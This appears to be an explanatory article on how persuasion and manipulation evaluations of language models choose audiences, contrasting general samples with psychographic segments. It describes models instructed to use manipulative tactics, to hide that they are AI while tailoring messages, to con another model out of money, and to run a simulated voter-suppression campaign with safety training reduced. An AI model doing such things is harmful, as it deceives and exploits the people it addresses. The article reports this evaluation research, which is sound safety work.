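# Psychographic segments as test audiences in persuasion evaluations of language models

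## Persuasion evaluations, audience segments and tailored messages

A persuasion evaluation measures how much a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe or do. Researchers give the model a position to argue for, have it write to people or talk with them, and measure how much their opinions change. AI companies, government institutes and universities run these tests because a system that shifts opinion cheaply and at scale would be useful to propagandists as well as to public health campaigns.

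Most persuasion evaluations of language models recruit a broad sample of adults and report an average result. Since the 1960s, marketers have instead divided the public into segments, or groups of people who share measured characteristics. These characteristics often include values and ways of living as well as age or income. Whether persuasion evaluations should use these segments depends on what an evaluation measures and what a segment could add to it.

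### How a persuasion experiment works

Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, take persuasion to mean an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. The usual way to measure it is a randomised experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three large ones with 76,977 adults in the UK. Their procedure, slightly simplified, went like this:

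1. Each participant gives some basic facts about themselves, and a computer picks a political issue for them at random.
2. The participant rates their agreement with three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100, and explains their view in a text box.
3. The computer assigns the participant at random to a treatment group or a control group. People in the treatment group hold a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that has instructions to argue for one side. People in the control group have no persuasive conversation.
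4. The participant rates the same statements again.
5. The researchers take the treatment group's mean final opinion and subtract the control group's.

The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement with the model's side between people who talked with a model and people who did not. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, it averaged 9.4 percentage points. This does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides, since large shifts in a few people or small shifts in many could produce the same average.

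Researchers can compare the two groups' final scores directly, without using the opinions from step 2, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured. The earlier opinions make the estimate more precise. Someone who starts at 85 will probably finish near 85 in either group, so adjusting for each person's starting score removes much of the variation between people and makes a small effect easier to detect. Some experiments skip the first measurement. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for their opinion only once, after most of them had read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.

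A control group is hard to omit because ratings can change without persuasion. People who answer the same question twice often answer it differently, and someone who has just spent ten minutes thinking about immigration may shift without hearing an argument. Comparing the two groups cancels out the influences they share, so the design of the control group determines which other explanations the experiment can rule out. Hackenburg and Margetts sent control participants straight to the opinion questions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched a video unrelated to politics or, for one of the two issues, sometimes browsed a blank page. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a quarter of the participants had a short chat about travel with the same chatbot. The travel chat is the strictest of these controls because it also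 accounts for any tendency to become more agreeable after a pleasant exchange with a chatbot.

The meaning of a persuasive effect also depends on which outcome a study measures and when. Noels and colleagues separate direct outcomes (a changed belief, attitude, intention or action) from proxies, such as readers' ratings of how convincing a message seems. Only direct outcomes show that anyone was persuaded. Most experiments measure opinion minutes after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with some of their participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, remained.

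### Segments, demographics and psychographics

A researcher can build segments from almost anything measurable. Demographic segments group people by age, sex, education, income and the like, while psychographic segments group them by psychological traits, values, interests and lifestyles. The two psychographic tools most relevant here come from marketing. In AIO questionnaires, people answer questions about their activities, interests and opinions, and analysts group those who answer alike. VALS, short for Values and Lifestyles, is a proprietary typology of US consumers that the research institute SRI International launched in 1978 and rebuilt in 1989.

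Researchers on AI persuasion disagree about which audience characteristics to use for tailoring messages. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 demographic and political facts about its readers, such as age, religion and party, and found no overall advantage from them. The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that "simple sociodemographics" were bound to give a null result and that tailoring needs rich psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) called this objection puzzling, because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and are what real campaigns have on file. Both arguments have merit, since a campaign's database is a good guide to what campaigns can do today but a poor guide to what a chatbot could do after learning someone's values from months of conversation.

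### Who is listening, and what the model knows about them

People who propose testing persuasion on segments may want to choose participants by segment and report each segment's results separately, or they may want the model to tailor its message to the segment it is addressing. An evaluation can do one without the other. Researchers can recruit by segment and give everybody the same text, or they can let a model tailor every message and report only the average result across all participants.

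In *Persuasive Political Targeting*, the political scientist James Druckman (2023) draws the same distinction for election campaigns. When a campaign sends likely supporters a reminder to vote, he counts it as targeting only if the reminder contains something chosen to resonate with those people in particular. A standard reminder sent to all of them does not qualify. Without that restriction, he argues, nearly all political persuasion would count as targeting, since campaigns always choose whom to talk to.

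An invented example shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. The audience has three segments of equal size, and the figures are mean opinions on a 0–100 scale after the experiment.

| Segment | Control group | After a generic message | After a tailored message | Effect of generic message | Effect of tailored message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home-centred | 50 | 52 | 52 | 2 | 2 |
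| Career-minded | 46 | 52 | 52 | 6 | 6 |
| Community-minded | 54 | 67 | 67 | 13 | 13 |
| Whole audience | 50 | 57 | 57 | 7 | 7 |

The average effect was 7 points, but the community-minded moved more than six times as far as the home-centred. Reporting by segment is therefore useful here, for instance to someone deciding whom to warn. But giving the model the segments did not make its messages more persuasive, because its generic message already worked as well on each segment as anything it could write for that segment.

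Tailoring helps only when different segments respond best to different messages. Suppose an audience has two segments of equal size, and message A moves them by 8 and 4 points while message B moves them by 6 and 3. A persuader should send A to everyone, because it works better than B in both segments, even though its effect is twice as large in the first. If B's effect in the second segment were 7 points instead of 3, A would average 6 points over the whole audience and B would average 6.5. Sending each segment its better message would average 7.5, one point more than sending B to everyone.

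Druckman discusses a reanalysis by Alexander Coppock and colleagues of 27 survey experiments on persuasion, in which none of six traits (age, education, gender, ideology, partisanship and race) changed how strongly people responded. Druckman thinks this does not show that tailoring is futile, because the messages were general rather than written for a particular kind of reader, and because six basic traits leave out most of what distinguishes people, including their values and motives. That seems right, but it only leaves open the possibility that tailoring works, which still has to be tested with tailored messages.

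Average effects can hide differences between subgroups even when messages aren't tailored. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on digital platforms for mostly reporting average effects. It cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but affected mobilisation differently across subgroups. Checking for subgroup differences can also produce false positives. Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether the effect of microtargeting (choosing or writing messages for individuals or small groups from data about them) varied with six traits. It varied only with age, with people aged 46 or over responding more than younger people. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one spurious difference is about one in four, so the age result is little more than a lead to follow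 up.

### Tailoring gain and matching effect

To find out whether tailoring works, an experiment has to compare a tailored message with something, and the choice of that something matters a great deal. Three kinds of message come up:

- A generic message aims to persuade anyone, and its writer has no information about the recipient.
- A tailored message suits the recipient's segment or individual profile.
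- A mismatched message suits a profile that is not the recipient's, such as an appeal to career prospects that reaches somebody who has retired.

The tailoring gain is the persuasive effect of the tailored message minus that of the best generic message. The matching effect is the persuasive effect of the tailored message minus that of a mismatched one. These two quantities can have opposite signs, although writers on personalised persuasion often treat them as the same thing.

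The experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts is useful because it had room for both. Besides the control group, some participants read a message that GPT-4 had written with no data about them, some read one that it had written from between one and nine of their real attributes, and some read one that it had written from false attributes. On support for NATO, one of four issues, the generic message moved opinion by 8.37 points, the tailored one by 5.62 and the mismatched one by 0.96. The matching effect was therefore 4.66 points and statistically solid. A study without the generic group would have reported that personalisation made GPT-4 almost six times as persuasive. Against the generic message, though, tailoring *lost* 2.75 points. (On the other three issues the researchers could not distinguish the matching effect from zero.)

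A tailored message can beat its mismatched counterpart and still do worse than a generic one, partly because a mismatched message can backfire. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) replace the usual pair of matched and mismatched with a continuum. It runs from messages that support a person's motives, through messages that neither support nor conflict with them, to messages that conflict with them, such as an appeal to set aside selfish desires shown to an openly selfish reader. A matched message may outperform a conflicting one because the match helps, because the conflict provokes resistance, or both. Only a comparison with a neutral message can separate these effects.

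Experiments suggest that much of the measured advantage of tailored messages comes from people's resistance to mismatched ones. In a study of 1,101 American adults, political appeals that clashed with readers' values reduced persuasion more than appeals in line with those values increased it. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier meta-analysis, pooled 702 experiments on messages matched to people's motives and found an average advantage of r = .20, a small-to-moderate correlation. The advantage was larger where the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, so some of the literature's apparent support for tailoring reflects the harm done by mismatched messages.

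The tailoring gain matters most in an evaluation of language models because the worry is that a model with data about its audience could persuade people more than the same model without it. A persuader without the data would send its best generic message, not a mismatched one, so the tailored message should be compared with the generic one. The matching effect is still useful for checking that the model's tailoring changed the message in a way that readers respond to, which is largely why Hackenburg and Margetts included their false-attribute group.

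The word "best" in the definition sets a demanding standard. The generic message in that experiment was whatever GPT-4 produced when asked for a persuasive argument, and it was not pretested against alternatives. Ben Tappin and colleagues used a stricter comparison in a 2022 study of video advertisements, described by MIT News in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first tested many ads on more than 23,000 people. Then they showed a new sample of over 5,000 either the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or an ad that a statistical model had picked for that viewer. Targeted ads were up to 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. Druckman reports that their advantage over an arbitrarily chosen ad was about 200%. Those ratios imply that the best generic ad was roughly 75% more persuasive than a random one, an improvement that would have been credited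 to targeting if the study had compared targeted ads only with random ones.

Noels and colleagues question the usefulness of asking whether personalisation can help at all. A persuader with data can always ignore it and send the generic message, so ideal tailoring should never do worse. They consider it more useful to ask how much each method of tailoring gains. This reasoning holds for a persuader who knows how each segment will respond. A language model has to predict responses from a profile, and it can predict badly or fall back on stereotypes, which is one of the explanations Hackenburg and Margetts offer for their results. Real tailoring gains can therefore be negative, and a study that finds a negative gain has measured how well a particular model tailors with particular data.

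### Persuasion and manipulation

None of these measures separates persuasion from manipulation, since both can move an opinion by the same amount. Manipulation has no agreed definition, but most accounts reserve the word for influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, whereas honest persuasion gives them reasons they can weigh. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an instruction to pack in facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight they tried, but only 62% of the claims one version of GPT-4o made under it were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. Tailoring attracts particular suspicion because it can draw on a person's vulnerabilities, as Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) note in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. It can also be covert. Hackenburg and Margetts told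 GPT-4 to conceal both the tailoring and the fact that it was an AI. To judge whether a model manipulated anyone, an evaluator has to check whether the claims in its messages were true and what the recipients knew about the source.

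## How present evaluations choose their audiences

Most persuasion evaluations use either crowd-workers, who complete surveys and small tasks online for pay, or other language models playing a person as their audience. Evaluators who recruit crowd-workers usually ask for adults from a particular country and little else. None of the evaluations below recruited people by their values or way of living, and most gave the model no profile of the person it was talking to.

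### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an unusually broad test on crowd-workers, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). It included nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Because they were studying manipulation, the researchers counted the manipulative tactics in the model's messages as well as measuring changes in what participants believed and did.

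The team ran one experiment in each country on each of three subjects:

- In the public policy experiments, each participant considered one of three national issues, such as whether UK private schools should lose their tax breaks. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group.
- In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
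- In the health experiments, participants compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one more effective and the other with fewer risks. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then chatted with a model told to pursue a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, using specific manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and that was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. Both kinds of chat lasted at least five exchanges. The rest, the control group, read six flip cards, each with a short argument or review.

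The flip cards in the Google DeepMind study were one-sided too. In the finance experiments, for example, a participant might see three points in favour of the risky fund and three against the stable one. The comparison therefore measures how much more a chat persuades than slanted text does, and a chat that does no better than the cards may still have changed many minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, compared their chatbots with no persuasive conversation.

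The researchers also classified each participant as persuaded or not, unlike the experiments that report an average shift in points. A participant who started on the opposite side from the message counted as persuaded only if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. One who started on the same side, or at exactly 50, had to move at least halfway from their starting score to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. This makes the results easy to picture but discards a lot of movement. For example, someone who went from 10 to 45 on a policy they had strongly opposed was not counted as persuaded.

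Dividing the study's published counts gives the following percentages.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Chat with hidden goal only | Chat with instructions to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
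| Finance: strengthened preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini did best in finance, where both kinds of chat clearly beat the cards on every measure except requests for an adviser. In public policy, it changed opinions and won more petition signatures, but the rise in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. In health, Gemini got more people to switch supplements than the cards did when it was instructed to manipulate. Without those instructions, it did worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Neither kind of chat changed what people did.

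People may be more open to persuasion about money than about their bodies, but the design doesn't rule out other explanations, and Akbulut and colleagues discuss several. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more appealing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. Participants also rated Gemini as more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

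Telling Gemini to manipulate people changed its messages far more than it changed the outcomes. In the policy chats, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Another language model counted these responses, and it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of deliberately hard cases. The two kinds of chat differed significantly on just three of the 12 outcomes in the table. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change toward the model's goal, while attacks on an out-group were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may well use guilt when a conversation is already going badly.

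### What the country comparison can show

Akbulut and colleagues included India partly because earlier research had concentrated on Western samples. For each outcome, they tested whether the share of participants showing it differed between countries. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise tests, whereas the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. (The count of five is from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives a slightly different one.) Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health experiments, by signing or paying for something, but less likely to strengthen their views.

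The researchers conclude that findings about manipulation in one country may not hold in another. This is plausible, but 22 out of 24 is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The tests pooled all participants in each country, including those who had only read flip cards, so they compare how often people did something, not how much the chatbot affected them. If half of Indian participants and a third of British ones signed a petition whether they chatted with Gemini or read the cards, the test would show a clear difference between the countries even though the chatbot had no more effect than the cards in either.

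The materials also differed by country. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the legal status of gig workers. British participants considered school taxes, high-speed rail and facial recognition. The Indian funds also had different expected returns. Some adaptation was unavoidable, since few people in Britain have a view on Indian fertiliser subsidies, but it means that the topics changed along with the country.

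Reporting results by psychographic segment could lead to the same mistake. Keen campaigners would probably sign more petitions than homebodies in every condition, even if they were no easier to persuade. To find out which segment is more susceptible, a researcher has to measure the persuasive effect in each segment against that segment's own control group, then compare the effects. The Google DeepMind experiments would allow this comparison for countries, because the team randomised people to treatments within each country.

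Akbulut and colleagues collected some psychographic data. All participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and their skill with it. People in the finance experiments also rated their appetite for financial risk, and people in the health experiments rated how much they thought about their health. The researchers published results by topic, treatment and country, but not by these traits.

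The timing of the questions would make such a breakdown hard to interpret anyway. Participants answered them after the persuasion, and someone whom a chatbot has just talked into the riskier fund may describe themselves as a bolder investor than they would have beforehand. Segments have to be based on measurements taken before the experiment, because otherwise the treatment can change who belongs to them.

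The researchers leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. Such a test is difficult at least partly for ethical reasons. The team considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, then debriefed participants and gave them a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood the debriefing. Recruiting people because they are vulnerable, and then letting a model exploit that vulnerability, would be much harder to justify to an ethics board, so the audiences that worry people most are among the least likely to appear in a human trial.

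### Anthropic's readers and the UK institute's volunteers

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, one of the first persuasion tests by a model developer. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read a short argument for it by a person or one of Anthropic's Claude models, and rated their support again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's strongest model, were about as persuasive as those by people. Every reader of a given argument saw the same text, so the study could not show whether tailoring arguments to readers makes them more persuasive. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and most of the concern has moved from single messages to conversations.

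The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with several universities on the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers recruited participants fluent in English from Prolific, a crowd-working platform, which they chose because earlier work had found its participants to be of better quality than those on rival platforms. Applicants had to pass a short writing test before the experiment.

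These choices make sense for an experiment that depends on typed conversation, and they don't undermine the comparison between treatment and control groups, because both were screened the same way. But they select people who write reasonably well and are used to following instructions on a screen. Participants needed only two turns of conversation to earn their fee, yet on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would put up with so much political argument from a chatbot outside a survey. If willingness to listen differs between segments, as seems likely, a paid audience hides some of the differences that a segmented evaluation is meant to find.

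The institute's experiments are also the only ones described here that sometimes gave the model data about the individual. In some conditions, the model's instructions included the participant's initial score and their written explanation of it. In others, the researchers trained the model, or a second model that picked its replies, on those answers plus nine demographic and political facts such as age and party. Adding this data made little difference to persuasion. None of the nine facts measured personality or lifestyle, although a written explanation can reveal something about a person's values.

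### Language models as the audience

Human trials are slow and expensive, and a developer may need results for a new model every few months. OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay avoid this problem by having one model persuade another. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of a second model instructed to act as though it had just received $100. In MakeMeSay, the tested model tries to steer the conversation so that its partner says a secret codeword without noticing the attempt. OpenAI reported results for both, with GPT-4o as the target, in its 2024 system card for o1, which describes the tests it ran on that model.

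A high score on MakeMePay shows that a model is good at persuading GPT-4o to give up imaginary money. This could be a useful warning sign, and because the target stays the same, developers can compare models. But the audience is one model with one set of instructions. GPT-4o may accept arguments that people would reject, or resist arguments that would persuade many of them. The test has no human results to check it against.

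Anthropic now uses a more elaborate simulation, which first appeared with a model called Mythos Preview. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of that model's system card, describes it. The model gets tools for a simulated social media platform, with moderators and opponents who push back, and has to run an influence operation from start to finish. In one scenario, the aim is to suppress voter turnout. Anthropic tests a version of the model with reduced safety training to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

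The results have become hard to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a score within the range that the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the evaluation appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too near the top to separate strong models from stronger ones. The company kept the subject for the next version, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November system card, lists a section on malicious influence campaigns in its contents.

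Making the task harder would fix the saturation but not the problem with the targets, since a model could still earn a top score by exploiting habits that only simulated people have. Akbulut and colleagues raise a similar objection to all tests without human participants. They argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, which a test without people cannot show. However, simulation allowed the same team to prompt Gemini more aggressively than their ethical rules permitted with people.

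Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, note that human studies are often costly and noisy, while simulations often miss the variety in how people respond to evidence. The usual way to add variety is to give a model a persona, such as that of a judge. They point out that this may change the model's tone and preferences without specifying how it updates its beliefs, which is what matters in a persuasion test.

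### What safety policies ask developers to test

Developers' policies help explain why audiences get so little attention. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company will watch for. The framework lists it as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the definition covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially "in identified high stakes contexts".

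This definition specifies contexts and the size of the change, but not whose beliefs change. The 2026 study likewise has separate experiments for policy, finance and health, but each uses a general pool of crowd-workers. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for its manipulation testing of models including Gemini 3 Pro, so the choice of audience affects decisions about real products.

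In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent policy, tracks as potential sources of severe harm. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for users and its guidelines for model behavior. Under that approach, whether a model complies with requests to manipulate people matters more than how well it can do so.

Some outside evaluators also measure willingness to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how often models attempt persuasion when asked to promote things like crime. An attempt counts whether or not it would convince anybody, so the make-up of the audience matters little.

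The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks for signatories to assess, and includes personalised targeting in its description of that risk. Akbulut and colleagues read the Code and the Act as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. An evaluation that gives every participant the same chatbot, with no profile of them, can measure some of those outcomes but not the effect of personalised targeting.

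| Evaluation | Audience | Recruitment | Subgroups reported | Data about the person given to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 (Akbulut and colleagues) | 10,101 people in the UK, US and India | Crowd-working platforms | Country | No profile, only what came up in the chat |
| UK AI Security Institute and universities, 2025 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 76,977 UK adults | Prolific, with a writing test | People who initially disagreed | In some conditions: initial opinion, reasons for it, nine demographic and political facts |
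| Anthropic, 2024 | People reading short arguments | Online | None by values or lifestyle | None |
| OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | GPT-4o playing the target | No people | None | No real person |
| Anthropic's influence-campaign test, 2026 | Simulated social media users | No people | None | No real person |

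## Three views on who the test audience should be

Evaluators could defensibly test language models on a general sample, on participants sorted by their values and way of living, or on participants sorted by something closer to the decision at stake, such as what they already think about it. Nobody seems to have set out any of these as a complete policy for testing language models, so each view below combines claims from several authors, most of whom were writing about selling products or winning elections.

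### Sorting people by values and lifestyle

The case for psychographic segments starts from the weakness of demographic ones. In 1964 the market researcher Daniel Yankelovich argued that age, sex, education and income no longer told companies enough about their customers, and that values, tastes and preferences were more likely to influence what people bought. Yankelovich and Meer (2006), in *Rediscovering Market Segmentation*, explain that by the early 1960s age and income no longer closely matched what people bought, because many people with little education had become well off, while others with sophisticated tastes had started watching prices.

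Researchers usually described mass audiences by demographics, social class and psychological characteristics. *Life Style Patterns*, by the lifestyle researcher Joseph Plummer, added activities, interests and opinions as a fourth dimension, which he considered more colourful than demographics and more useful than psychological characteristics. In a 1974 article, Plummer combined this idea with market segmentation. His main reason, quoted in Saylor Academy's course material, was that lifestyle segments produce "identifiable whole persons rather than isolated fragments". A copywriter who knows only that a reader is 45 and earns $60,000 has little to base a message on. If the copywriter also knows that she restores furniture at weekends and distrusts large companies, the message can address her interests and opinions. A language model could presumably use the same details.

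Researchers on psychological targeting argue that people act for reasons, so a message should work best when it offers readers something they already want. Two people of the same age, income and party may both be open to a flu vaccination, one to protect her grandchildren and the other to avoid losing a week's pay. Choosing the right argument for each requires knowing their motives, which their demographics would not reveal. Teeny and Matz therefore object that tests of demographic tailoring examine the wrong kind of tailoring. Matz and colleagues have run experiments on advertisements matched to personality, and the meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues gives the idea some support.

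Another argument, based on safety, is that an average can hide a susceptible minority. Suppose one model moves everyone by 5 points on a 100-point scale, while another moves 95% of people by 2 points and the remaining 5% by 62. Both have an average effect of 5 points, but the second model is much more worrying because it can move one person in 20 from one side of the scale to the other.

Psychographic segments would reveal this minority only if its members were more common in some segments than in others. If they made up 5% of every segment, each segment would show the same 5-point effect as the whole sample. Evaluators could also find signs of such a minority without segments, by checking whether very large shifts are more common in the treatment group than in the control group. Segments might then help to identify these people, which matters to anyone who wants to protect them.

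### What European law protects

The EU AI Act supports the case for psychographic segments less than it may seem to. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

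Values, personality and lifestyle are not on that list. The omission is probably deliberate, since Article 5 mentions personality in its restrictions on social scoring and on predicting crime from someone's profile. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities therefore gives evaluators much more reason to test how models affect older people, disabled people or people in poverty than how they affect a psychographic segment such as ambitious career-changers.

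A separate ban in Article 5 leaves more room for psychographics. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour harmfully, whoever the target is. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* tells authorities to consider the effect on an "average" individual within the targeted group, though they may consider specific individuals instead where manipulation is highly personalised. If a manipulative campaign targeted people with a certain lifestyle, they could presumably be the relevant group.

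The European Commission takes this "average" individual from consumer law, where the term means a reasonably well-informed and observant person, not the average participant in an experiment. Under that law, authorities must judge for themselves how such a person would typically react. An experiment on the targeted group could inform that judgement, but a persuasive effect of 5 or 10 points would not by itself show that a system had broken the law.

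### Using one large general sample

Dividing people into segments adds little if most of them respond to persuasion in much the same way. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) argues that different groups move in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they encounter the same persuasive information. Republicans and Democrats may start and end far apart on immigration, but an argument for immigration makes both a little more favourable to it.

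One of his examples is an experiment with Emily Ekins and David Kirby on a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican. The article, about 1,000 words long, argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Only the treatment group read it, then both the treatment and control groups rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 people from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats.

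Coppock describes these differences in size as mild. That is reasonable because he is mainly arguing against the theory that people harden their views when they meet opposing arguments, and no group's average view hardened here. But the differences matter to an evaluator who wants to know which group was more susceptible, since the Republicans on Mechanical Turk moved twice as far as the Democrats. Based on the published standard errors, that gap of 0.59 points is larger than chance would usually produce, while the gap among the professionals could easily be due to chance.

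In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign, using 49 real campaign advertisements. In most weeks of the study, a new sample watched one campaign advertisement, two, or an advertisement for car insurance, then answered questions about the candidates. The campaign advertisements moved ratings of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

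Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similarly small amounts, as did people inside and outside the states where the election was closest, so the averages did not seem to hide large effects in particular groups. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. Coppock and colleagues conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying to target or tailor their advertisements.

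For language models, this view suggests recruiting as many people as possible, giving them all the model's best generic message, and reporting one precise average. Measuring segments would cost money that could go towards a larger sample or more topics. Coppock and colleagues, for example, did not measure personality or moral values because they preferred to spend their budget on many short surveys instead of fewer long ones.

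Segments also create more opportunities for false findings, since eight segments allow 28 pairwise comparisons. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only significant results, readers would have seen just four of the 59 estimates for candidate ratings: a large positive effect in October, a large negative one in May and two other negative ones in October. Theorists might then have tried to explain why one advertisement succeeded and three backfired, although the full set of results suggests that most of the variation was noise.

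This is a strong case for a general sample, but there are several problems with extending it to language models.

The effects in the 2016 experiments varied little in absolute terms but perhaps a lot in proportion to their average. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on candidate ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07 points across experiments, more than the average effect of 0.05. On that estimate, an advertisement one standard deviation above the average would be more than twice as persuasive as the average one. Campaigns can ignore this variation when the effects are so small. Conversations with language models have had much larger effects, and doubling one of those would matter a great deal.

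The advertisements also provided weak evidence that matching can work. Those favouring the Democrats moved Democratic viewers by 0.106 points, while those favouring the Republicans moved them by −0.026, which was indistinguishable from zero. Republican viewers did not respond more to their own side's advertisements, so Coppock and colleagues call this only partial support for matching.

Most importantly for tailoring, Coppock limits his claim to facts and arguments. He excludes group cues, which are messages about which groups support a position, because they can push people in opposite directions. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republicans like it more and Democrats like it less. A language model given someone's party could choose which supporters to mention, and one given the person's values could do the same with churches, unions or environmental groups.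 The evidence that people respond in parallel therefore does not cover one of the more obvious ways for a model to tailor a message.

### Dividing people by what bears on the decision

Evaluators who doubt that everyone responds alike could divide people by characteristics directly related to the topic, such as their prior opinion, their knowledge, their country or a known vulnerability, instead of by lifestyle. This view draws on marketing research, including work by Yankelovich himself.

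His 1964 article was less psychographic than its reputation suggests. According to CBS News' *Rediscovering Market Segmentation*, a summary of the 2006 article with notes on earlier reading, it applied seven nondemographic methods of segmentation to ten products. These included grouping buyers by how they define value, what they think the product is for, how confident they feel about choosing between brands and how easily they change their minds. Most of these criteria describe a buyer's relationship to a product or purchase, with little about the buyer's lifestyle.

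Four decades later, Yankelovich and Meer complained that marketers had forgotten this. They accept that psychographics may capture something true about people's lifestyles, attitudes and aspirations, but call it "very weak" at predicting what people will buy in any given product category. They think past purchases, brand loyalty and willingness to trade up are better predictors.

Their main cautionary example is a company they call HomeAirCo, which makes and installs home heating and cooling systems. It paid for an expensive study that sorted consumers into five types, and its advertising agency built an entertaining campaign around them. In one advertisement, a "Traditionalist" man botched a repair while his wife nagged him to call HomeAirCo. In another, a woman did yoga in a perfectly conditioned room. But every segment contained the same number of HomeAirCo customers, so the company still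 didn't know who was likely to upgrade. The study had also missed people buying older houses in affluent areas, even though the company's experience suggested they were the best prospects.

HomeAirCo's segments may have described real differences between people, but those differences were unrelated to the outcome the company cared about. A persuasion evaluation could fail in the same way if its segments differed in hobbies, values and favourite television programmes but responded equally to a chatbot.

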